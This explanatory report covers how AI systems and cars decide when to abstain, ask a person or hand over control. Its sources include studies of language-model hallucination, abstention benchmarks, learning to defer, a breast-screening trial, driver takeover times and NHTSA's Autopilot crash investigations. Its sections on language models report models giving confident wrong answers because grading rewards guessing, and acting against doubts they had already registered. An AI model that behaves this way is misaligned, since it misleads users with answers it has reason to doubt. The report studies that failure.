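A designer can train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. The networks agree on familiar input because the training data constrain them, but they extrapolate differently on unfamiliar input. Suppose five networks each give a familiar but ambiguous object a 60% probability of being a truck. For an unfamiliar object, three might give almost 100% and two almost 0%. The average is about 60% in both cases, so the spread of the answers can distinguish ignorance from ambiguity when a single output probability cannot.

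This signal misses mistakes that all the models share. If five classifiers all rely on length, they will all label the train a truck. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one, which is a constraint in a car that has to process many images a second.

To check a language model's answers for disagreement, it is enough to ask the same model several times. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for a co-author's birthday three times and got different dates, all wrong. The disagreement was a good warning. When they asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered either 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, so a tester who trusted the more frequent answer would have been wrong, however often the model gave it.

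### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A detector of unfamiliar input compares each new case with the training data and flags those that differ too much. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the simplest arrangement, a separate filter that examines the input before the main model does. The filter works with any model, including one already in use, saves computing on the cases it rejects, and makes the reason for a rejection clear.

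Because the filter does not use the model's output, it cannot learn from the model's mistakes, and it generally fails to detect ambiguous inputs. Two roads that look alike in fog may both resemble thousands of training images and so pass the filter, even if the model cannot tell them apart. The filter can also reject cases that the model would have handled well. A truck painted bright purple may be unlike any truck in the training set but still be easy to recognize and avoid.

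The alarm level is a threshold too, and false alarms add up quickly on video. If a designer sets the detector to flag the most unusual 1% of ordinary images, it will raise about 18 false alarms a minute with a camera taking 30 images a second. The designer can require several flagged images in a row before raising an alarm, but that delays real alarms.

Hendrickx and colleagues also describe models that treat rejection as another possible output and learn it along with the task. This can work better than a separate filter because training adjusts prediction and rejection together, but it is harder to build and can't simply be added to an existing model. A language model trained to answer "I don't know" is close to this design.

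### Monitoring the sensors

Sensor-health monitors check whether the input is fit to use, regardless of the model's output. Software can check that camera images arrive on time, change while the car is moving and have enough contrast, and that nothing is blocking part of the lens. It can also compare sensors, since a vehicle that appears on radar at 80 meters but not on camera suggests a problem with one of the two. Tesla's degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility has become poor, is one such monitor.

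A monitor can also measure how far the car can see, for instance by recording the distance at which the software loses the lane markings. This distance is useful even without an estimate of the chance of error. In the earlier braking example, cutting the visible distance from 100 meters to 60 lowers the highest safe speed from about 83 km/h to about 63 km/h.

A model can misread the picture from a healthy sensor, even when the camera facing the train is clean and in perfect focus. Comparing sensors fails when one cause, such as heavy snow, affects all of them. A monitor that compares each day's images with the previous day's can miss slow deterioration. Delay matters here as it does for the other detectors, because a vehicle at 108 km/h travels 90 meters while a monitor waits for three seconds of bad images.

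Because these signals miss different errors, a designer can have the system hand over control when any one of them crosses its threshold, but this causes more needless handovers. If four independent signals each give a false alarm in 1% of ordinary situations, at least one of them will do so in almost 4%.

### Why language models guess

Language models are the best-measured case because researchers can put the same thousand questions to dozens of them and check every answer. These results for text do not show how often a car's perception software is overconfident, because developers train that software on different data for a different task.

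Developers first train a language model to imitate a large body of text, then train it further to be useful. Kalai and colleagues prove that the first stage leads to errors even if everything in the text is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. At this stage, the model's confidence may still be a good guide to whether it is right. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before OpenAI applied reinforcement learning, but less so afterward.

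Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after the second stage of training because of how the field grades them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 365 such questions, it can expect to gain one point and make 364 false statements, while a model that always answers "I don't know" gains nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though it may rate such an answer below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

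A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose k points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × k

points from answering. This is greater than zero when p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets t = k/(1 + k) and solves for k, which gives a penalty of t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs 3 (the paper prints 2, a slip) and a threshold of 90% needs 9. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam score, with t now standing for the required confidence.

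Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. Otherwise, a model that often abstains may be better for some users and one that rarely abstains may be better for others. When the threshold is stated, the same model can be best at every level by answering more questions at 50% than at 90%. Testers can check this by comparing its accuracy and error rates across thresholds. The proposal treats all wrong answers as equally bad, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

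The argument shows what a model would do if its developers trained it only to maximize test scores. It does not establish how much of real models' guessing comes from grading. Comparing models before and after particular kinds of training helps answer that question.

### Questions that have no good answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models notice when they should not give a definite answer. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but does not mention the dog's weight.

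The benchmark brings together 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on recent events or are matters of opinion. Others lack a necessary detail or don't make clear what the person wants. The researchers created some of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They put the questions to 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have, counting a caveat or a request for clarification as abstaining. Another language model judged the responses and was correct on 88% of those that people also checked.

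Abstention results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical cases. Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, made abstention worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects the training had emphasized. When the researchers let one of the reasoning models write more steps, it solved more of the answerable problems but became no better at abstaining, and on one dataset it became worse.

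Another comparison used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved in the early stages, except on questions with missing context. It then declined after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct. The decline is what one would expect if rewarding only right answers encourages guessing. However, the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, and varying the reasoning effort of another model, OpenAI's o1, gave mixed results.

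The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. So at least part of the problem is that models do not act on a signal they already have. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention just by adding instructions that described when to abstain, without causing many more needless refusals, though they doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness.

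### How 2026 models do when wrong answers cost points

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that penalises wrong answers, built by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models cannot search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The net score runs from −100 to 100. In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

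Scores rose quickly after that. The table adds Artificial Analysis's results for GPT-5.5, listed in spring 2026, and for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, published that September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also includes the leading result from the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that removed questions that had become too easy. Some entries are calculated from rounded figures.

| Model | Version of test | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
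|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

These models improved mainly by answering more questions correctly. Fable 5.1 answered almost twice as many correctly as Claude 4.1 Opus, but on the remaining questions it was more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain, compared with the older model. This may be partly because the questions a strong model still cannot answer correctly are also the ones where it is hardest to tell that its answer is likely to be wrong. Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Fable 5 and about as many more wrong ones, so the net score did not change. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, the same answers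 would have put Fable 5.1 more than 14 points behind Fable 5.

Google's Gemini 4 models are much more cautious. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first on this test at its release in October, which a model could not achieve by refusing everything, although refusing nearly everything can produce a low figure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains on a broader index partly to fewer invented answers.

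Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score when the penalty is 1 point. With a 9-point penalty, it would score about −29, and Carbon would beat it by answering as few as 6% of the questions correctly. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.2, because nobody told it about the larger penalty, and it might have abstained more if told. A test with stated thresholds, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would show whether it does.

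Grading has begun to change, but new rules can have flaws too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10% of the company's main index to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low hallucination rate (the fifth column of the table). Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every hundred, where it had previously abstained. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the same number of wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The index would fall slightly even though the model had made no new mistakes, a flaw the net score does not have.

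All of these scores measure recall of facts. They do not show whether the 2026 models would notice that the dog's weight is missing.

### Agents that stop to ask a person

A language model working as an agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending messages, and can pause at any step to ask a person. Each pause is a small handover of control, and the task can usually wait for the person's answer.

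As before, an agent deciding whether to ask a question should weigh the time needed to answer it against the expected loss from guessing wrong. If an answer takes two minutes and a wrong guess means ten minutes of rework, the agent should ask when its chance of guessing wrong is above 20%. If a wrong guess would delete data that took 40 hours to collect, it should ask when that chance is above about 0.08%. An agent that pauses at one fixed level of confidence will therefore ask too often about trivial choices and too rarely about irreversible ones. A question about what the client wants is also more useful before three hours of work than after it.

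Grading can discourage agents from pausing, just as it discourages "I don't know" as an answer. SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining, scores an agent by whether its software patch passes a set of tests. An agent that stops because the request is unclear gets the same zero as one that submits a broken patch. Some newer tests penalize careless work. Artificial Analysis lists one that counts only objectives completed without breaking the rules set for the agent, and a legal test that gives no credit for work containing a material hallucination. Such rules increase the penalty for errors, but asking a question helps the agent's score only if somebody in the test can answer it. A simulation of telephone-company support comes closer to providing this, since the agent and the user have to act together to fix the problem.

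Counting how often an agent pauses does not show whether it pauses at the right moments. Suppose an agent stops to ask a question in 10 of 100 tasks, and people judge 8 of those questions necessary. If they also check the other 90 tasks and find 12 in which the agent guessed when it should have asked, then it asked in only 8 of the 20 tasks that needed a question. Interruptions by users reveal some of the missed cases, but only those that the users noticed in time.

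An experiment can directly measure how often an agent fails to ask for information it needs and how often it asks unnecessarily. The researcher removes one essential detail from half of the tasks, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with their mathematics problems, and lets the agent ask a person who can supply it. A good agent would ask in most of the altered tasks and few of the others, and would ask before taking any step that depends on the missing detail.

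## Handing over to a person: who is better placed, and how much time is needed

Researchers use the term deferral for handing a case to a person who may also find it hard. The system should defer when the person's expected loss on that particular case is lower than its own. Neither the person's overall record nor the system's own confidence is enough to decide this. For example, a doctor may find a skin photograph just as hard to judge as the program that referred it did. This is less of a concern when an AI agent asks its user which files to delete, because the user usually knows.

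### Comparing the system with the person, case by case

Suppose a clinic has 300 photographs, 100 of each kind in the table, and all mistakes are equally costly. The figures are invented.

| Kind of photograph | System right | Doctor right | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole, sharp image | 97% | 95% | System |
| Unusual mark, blurred image | 60% | 50% | System |
| Condition common in the clinic but rare in the training data | 92% | 99% | Doctor |

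If the system refers every case in which it is less than 90% confident, the doctor gets the blurred images and the clinic can expect 61 mistakes, compared with 51 if the system handles every case and 56 if the doctor does. Referring only cases of the condition the doctor knows well reduces the total to 44. The confidence threshold leads to more mistakes because it gives the doctor the cases the doctor handles worst, and leaves the system with cases in which it is fairly sure but the doctor is surer.

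*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the exact rule for when all mistakes are equally bad. The system should defer if, given what it can see of the case, the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. If consulting the expert uses up something valuable, such as a doctor's time, the designer adds that to the expected loss from deferring. Chow's rule is the special case in which the expected loss from deferring is always the same, so it treats the doctor as equally good at everything.

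The difficulty is estimating how likely the expert is to be right. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to pass a decision to someone downstream. Mozannar and Sontag's version needs past cases with the input, the right answer and the expert's answer. They add "defer" to the classifier's possible answers. Training rewards the classifier for the right answer in every case, and also for "defer" whenever the expert was right.

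With enough data and a flexible enough network, the "defer" output exceeds the output for the best answer exactly when the expert is more likely than the system to be right. For the condition that the doctor knows well, the outputs would settle at about 0.50 for "defer" and 0.46 for the best answer, so the system would defer. For the blurred images, they would be 0.33 and 0.40, so the system would answer despite being unsure.

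A simpler method is to train the classifier first, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare it with the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the classifier is too simple to handle every case. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups. A classifier trained on both groups may fit neither well, while one trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well.

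Both methods assume that experts will keep performing as they did in the training data, but people improve with practice. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, followed 25 trainee remote drivers over more than 14,000 km in Las Vegas, with a safety driver in each car. The safety drivers' interventions became much rarer over each trainee's first 400 km, then levelled off. A deferral rule fitted to the first 200 km would soon underestimate the same drivers.

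### When the experts are busy

Referring a case to a person can also delay every case behind it. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) modeled a system in which a language model can send doubtful answers to a queue of experts. Deferring carries a penalty, M, which combines the penalty for the review with the future penalty for lengthening the queue. If the penalty for a wrong answer is E, the system should defer when its chance of being right is below 1 − M/E.

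Suppose a wrong answer counts as 10 units of loss and a review as 1. If sending one more case to review would delay nobody, the system should defer whenever it is less than 90% likely to be right. If the queue is long enough that one more case would add 2 units of loss through delay, the threshold falls to 70%. When the queue is full, the system has to answer every case itself, whatever its chance of being right.

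The system in this model must also learn how accurate it is at each confidence level, but it finds out the right answer only for cases that it defers. If its first few answers at some level happen to be right, it may stop deferring at that level and never get the feedback that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system assume the lowest accuracy that the evidence so far makes plausible, so it defers more at first. In a test on medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could review each case before the next arrived, but it became essential when they fell behind.

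The experts in this model are always right, so it leaves out the problem of the blurred photographs. Most research on deferral instead leaves out the limits on staffing and workload that real organizations face, as *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out. It usually pairs one model with one person and learns the rule for deferring from old records.

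### A trial in breast cancer screening

In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested dividing cases between AI and doctors on 31,301 women screened in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024. They applied two procedures to the same examinations. In the usual one, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI labeled low-risk examinations normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support.

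The AI procedure cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract reproduced by the Institut national du cancer (2026), France's cancer institute. The detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 31 more cancers in a trial of this size. But the recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, rose by 14.8%, and the trial could not show that it stayed within the margin set in advance. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of recalled women who had cancer held steady.

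The sorting cannot explain the extra detections, because an examination the AI labels normal never leads to a diagnosis. The gain must have come from the third of examinations that radiologists read with the AI's support. The trial is good evidence for the whole procedure, but the improvement in detection could hide some cancers that the sorting missed.

Norwegian screening records suggest how many cancers AI sorting could miss. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* looked at the 70% of examinations that an AI system scored as least suspicious. This group contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had detected, or about one per 6,700 examinations in the group. It also contained 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after radiologists have found nothing to act on. Sending those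 625 cases to a radiologist would have gained little, since radiologists had already missed or dismissed them.

A Dutch study instead sorted examinations by the AI's uncertainty. The AI decided whether to recall a woman if it was confident, and two radiologists decided if it was not. Applied to more than 41,000 old mammograms, this approach would have cut the workload by 38% with similar recall and detection rates, according to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025). The study used old readings, so it could not show whether radiologists read differently when they see only the difficult cases.

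### What a driver has to do in the time available

Whether a driver is the better choice also depends on how much notice they get, as in the earlier inequality for yielding or continuing. Within the notice period, they have to reach the controls, understand the scene and carry out a maneuver.

Touching the controls is the quickest part of a takeover. Researchers time it from the request until the driver puts their hands on the wheel or presses a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports that this time varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex.

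Researchers more often measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which many define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. But a driver can steer before understanding the scene. In a 2013 experiment covered by the same review, drivers with seven seconds' notice made their first input after 2.9 seconds on average and still had a poor grasp of the situation.

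The quality of the maneuver is harder to measure, and the review lists 38 indicators with no agreed standard. If a driver brakes hard and stays far from the obstacle, some researchers count it as a good takeover, while others object to the abrupt braking. A short takeover time may also be a sign of danger, because drivers with very little notice tend to react quickly but brake or steer violently.

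### How long takeovers take in experiments

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The shortest average was 0.69 seconds. The longest was 19.79 seconds, from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

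The table shows how much the average changed when researchers compared two conditions within the same experiment.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long notice instead of short | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device instead of not using one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
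| Reading or watching something hands-free instead of doing nothing | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover in the experiment instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound instead of by a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

Drivers take much longer to take over when they are holding a phone than when they are watching a video on a fixed screen, partly because they have to put the phone down and move both arms. The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer experiments. Closing one's eyes is also milder than falling asleep, and Zhang and colleagues could not examine drowsiness because researchers often did not record it.

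Drivers also take control more slowly when they have more time, because they check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. The average takeover time therefore partly reflects how much time the experimenters allowed, and is a poor measure of how fast people can react when they have to.

More recent experiments show the same pattern. In a 2024 study covered in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, the average takeover time was 2.07 seconds with three seconds' notice and 3.47 seconds with eleven. The evidence on age is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect, but in a 2018 experiment with drivers who were reading, older drivers averaged 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84) and younger drivers 3.61 seconds (SD 1.79).

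### Why the average driver is the wrong basis for a threshold

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so an average hides the drivers most likely to crash. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite an earlier experiment in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency.

Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times. Suppose also that holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds to the average and increases the standard deviation in proportion. The proportional increase is a reasonable assumption because Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation rise together, with a correlation of 0.82. The table shows the share of drivers who would not have taken over in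 time.

| Notice given | Late, without a phone | Late, holding a phone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 41% | 71% |
| 5 seconds | 9% | 29% |
| 7 seconds | 2% | 11% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 2% |

If a designer gave everyone the average time, two in five drivers would not have enough. Using a phone adds 44% to the average, but with ten seconds' notice it makes late takeovers about eight times as common. Small increases in the average can therefore greatly increase the number of drivers who take over too late. The curve probably understates the problem because it describes people who are awake and willing to respond. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot be used to determine how much notice is safe, since crashes may come from extreme cases such as a driver asleep at the wheel.

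Experimenters have recommended from 5 to 15 seconds' notice. In the experiments behind those recommendations, the suggested notice exceeded the average takeover time by about 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. The right amount also depends on the driver. Older people in one study preferred 45 seconds of notice over 15.

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Participants know they cannot be hurt, which may make them slower than they would be on a road. They also know researchers are studying them, which probably makes them faster. Repeated testing probably speeds them up too, because most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, and a driver's second takeover is about a second quicker than the first. The averages leave out participants who never respond, which makes the results look better than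 they were. An hour in a laboratory also cannot reproduce months of uneventful commuting, after which a driver may have stopped expecting any request.

### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in their own cars, mostly in North America. The cars spanned 99 models with Level 2 systems and were equipped with openpilot, driver-assistance software that can either control the car or record data while the factory system drives. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the system switched off. They excluded takeovers in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, which left 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic.

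In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system switched off, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. Pressing the brake commonly switches these systems off. The logged time of disengagement therefore does not reliably show when or why a driver decided to intervene.

Danger often kept increasing after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that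 about a quarter of these conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

The delay comes from physics as well as human slowness. Suppose the gap to the vehicle ahead is 30 meters and is closing at 10 meters per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. To increase the time to collision, the driver must brake harder than the vehicle ahead by more than 3.3 meters per second squared. If half a second passes without braking, the gap shrinks to 25 meters and the difference must be more than 4 meters per second squared.

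These figures do not show that the drivers made matters worse, because people often take over when a gap is already closing, and it keeps closing until the brakes take effect. Wang and Zhou could not establish what would have happened if the system had stayed on. Their drivers are also unlikely to be typical, since many volunteered recordings from cars with add-on software. The study does show that a handover is not complete when the driver first touches the brake. A Level 3 driver who has been reading would be less prepared to take over than these Level 2 drivers, who were supposed to be watching the road and had often already begun to act.

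### Does Level 3 ask too much of people?

Critics of Level 3 driving automation argue that people stop paying attention when they have nothing to do, need several seconds to regain it when the car hands over control, and may have less time than that in an emergency. If all three claims are true, a person cannot be a reliable fallback in emergencies, when one is needed most.

The claim about attention is hard to dispute, since Level 3 explicitly allows people to look away. Investigations of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot have found that attention is a concern even at Level 2. The evidence also supports the claim that people are slow to recover control. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, a typical takeover takes 2.15 seconds at Level 3 or above and 1.62 seconds at Level 2, and slow drivers need far longer. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 emergency takeovers in which the car was rapidly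 closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of them, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

Carmakers can accept all of this and still defend Level 3, because they intend the car to handle emergencies without the driver's help. The car operates only on simple roads, gives long notice of a handover, and stops by itself if nobody responds. On this view, a driver who responds too slowly causes an unnecessary stop.

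UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries use to approve Level 3 lane-keeping systems, writes this defense into law. It limits the systems to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the maximum speed from the original 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls the request to the driver a "transition demand". After issuing one, the car must keep driving and must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting its stopping maneuver, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start at once. During the maneuver, it should normally brake at no more than 4 meters per second squared. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer by itself.

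The car must also check that someone is available to take over. In the past 30 seconds, it must have detected at least two kinds of sign, such as eye movements, head movements or use of the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. This rule addresses sleeping drivers, whom the takeover experiments mostly leave out.

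The ten seconds are the minimum wait before the car starts to stop, so the driver may have less than that before a hazard. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching it. Ten seconds of driving followed by braking at the normal limit takes about 200 meters at 60 km/h and about 525 meters at 130 km/h. A car's sensors may not detect a stationary truck that far ahead. For an unplanned event, the regulation requires the car to request a takeover when it detects the event. If that is too late for the driver, the car has to handle the event itself.

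At higher speeds, the defense therefore depends less on the driver and more on the car's ability to stop safely. Such stops may be frequent. Xu and colleagues cite traffic-simulation research in which between 7.7% and 16.2% of handovers led to an automatic stop, though these lasted five seconds at most. The percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly drivers react and are much higher than the late shares in the ten-second row of the table above. Even so, a stop in a live lane is much more dangerous for the vehicles behind at 130 km/h than in a traffic jam.

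China has moved toward Level 3 in stages. In November 2023, four government departments started a pilot program to approve Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles for use on roads. Xu and colleagues list BYD, Mercedes-Benz and BMW among the companies licensed to test Level 3 cars, though these licenses don't allow them to sell the cars.

The critics' argument is strongest where the car does not detect the danger. In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing takeovers, Wang and Zhou saw a vehicle ahead on video that was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late, or did not match it. They could not tell whether a sensor or the software was responsible, and these were Level 2 systems, which do not have to meet Level 3 requirements. But a car that has not detected a truck will neither brake for it nor prompt the driver to take over, however much notice the law requires. An attentive driver at Level 2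 can still see the truck and brake, but a driver at Level 3 may be watching a film and not see it in time.

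## Late and missing handovers in crash investigations

When a car that was steering itself hits something, investigators can often use its logs and video to work out when the software warned the driver, when it switched off and when the driver braked. These times help them distinguish three kinds of failure.

| Failure | Signs in the data | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed danger: the system never recognized it | No warning and no braking by the car | Better detection, or keeping the system off such roads |
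| Late handover: the system recognized the danger but left too little time | A warning or braking by the car just before impact | A lower threshold, or slowing down earlier |
| Unready driver: the system yielded in time, but the person could not use the time | An early warning followed by a poor response or none | Better monitoring of the driver, or a safe stop if nobody responds |

Software that misses a danger has failed even if the driver was also inattentive. If it does not detect a parked truck while the driver is reading a message, the driver's inattention explains why nobody corrected the failure, but the software still never handed over control. The distinction matters here because all the crashes below involved Level 2 systems, which do not have to warn the driver.

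### Sixteen crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot because of crashes at emergency scenes. Autopilot is Tesla's Level 2 combination of adaptive cruise control and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Since January 2018, Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control had hit vehicles at eleven scenes where emergency crews were already at work. NHTSA reported that most of these crashes happened after dark, at scenes with markings such as flashing lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board and cones.

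In June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA22002). By then it had sixteen crashes to examine, all on controlled-access highways, including some into road maintenance trucks. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, on average. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Forward collision warnings went off immediately before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half.

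At 108 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs about 100 meters to stop. At that speed, an attentive driver would have had eight seconds, or 240 meters, which is more than twice the necessary distance, while someone who waited for Autopilot to give up control would have had one second, or 30 meters, which is less than a third of it.

In these crashes, Autopilot therefore missed the danger or handed over control too late. The collision warnings suggest that most of the cars eventually detected the obstacle, but NHTSA did not publish when each car first detected it, so we cannot tell which failure occurred in each of the sixteen crashes. It is much clearer that Autopilot did not hand over control in time for a driver to use it.

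NHTSA had more detailed data on eleven of the crashes. None of those eleven drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Yet the cars recorded all of them as having their hands on the wheel, which was how Autopilot checked that they were engaged. Nine of the cars gave no alert about driver engagement before the final minute leading up to the collision, and four of those nine gave none at all during that use of Autopilot.

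Hands on the wheel were evidently a poor measure of attention. Some drivers may also have been watching the road and waiting for the car to brake, as it had before. A driver who trusts the car for too long and one who is daydreaming look much the same in the logs.

### What a last-second switch-off shows

The timing of Autopilot's switch-offs in the sixteen crashes does not show that Tesla designed the system to switch off just before impact so that the company could blame the driver, as some suspect. A driver who notices a fire truck at the last moment and switches the system off by braking will produce the same record. Software that loses its planned path when an obstacle fills the camera's view could also produce it. NHTSA did not publish the cause of each switch-off. Showing intent would require other evidence, such as code or design documents.

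Switching Autopilot off just before impact would also be a poor way to keep a crash out of NHTSA's count. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a later request about Autopilot, included any crash in which the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Federal crash-reporting rules also cover a period before the impact. A last-second switch-off would mislead only people who counted crashes with Autopilot still on at impact, and they would miss many of the sixteen.

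The transfer of control came too late to work as a handover. In the takeover experiments described earlier, a typical Level 2 takeover took 1.62 seconds, which is longer than the average notice in these crashes and doesn't include the time needed to choose a maneuver. If the software switched itself off, it did so only when the danger was very close, as tends to happen with a threshold on present confidence. If the driver's braking switched it off, the driver took over late without any handover from the software.

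### The wider pattern in EA22002

Before closing the investigation in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into 211 in which the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, 145 in which the car left a slippery road, and 111 in which the driver had turned off Autosteer, apparently by accident.

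The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA studied 143 of them in detail, and in 109 of those it could measure how long the hazard had been visible (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

| Time for which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

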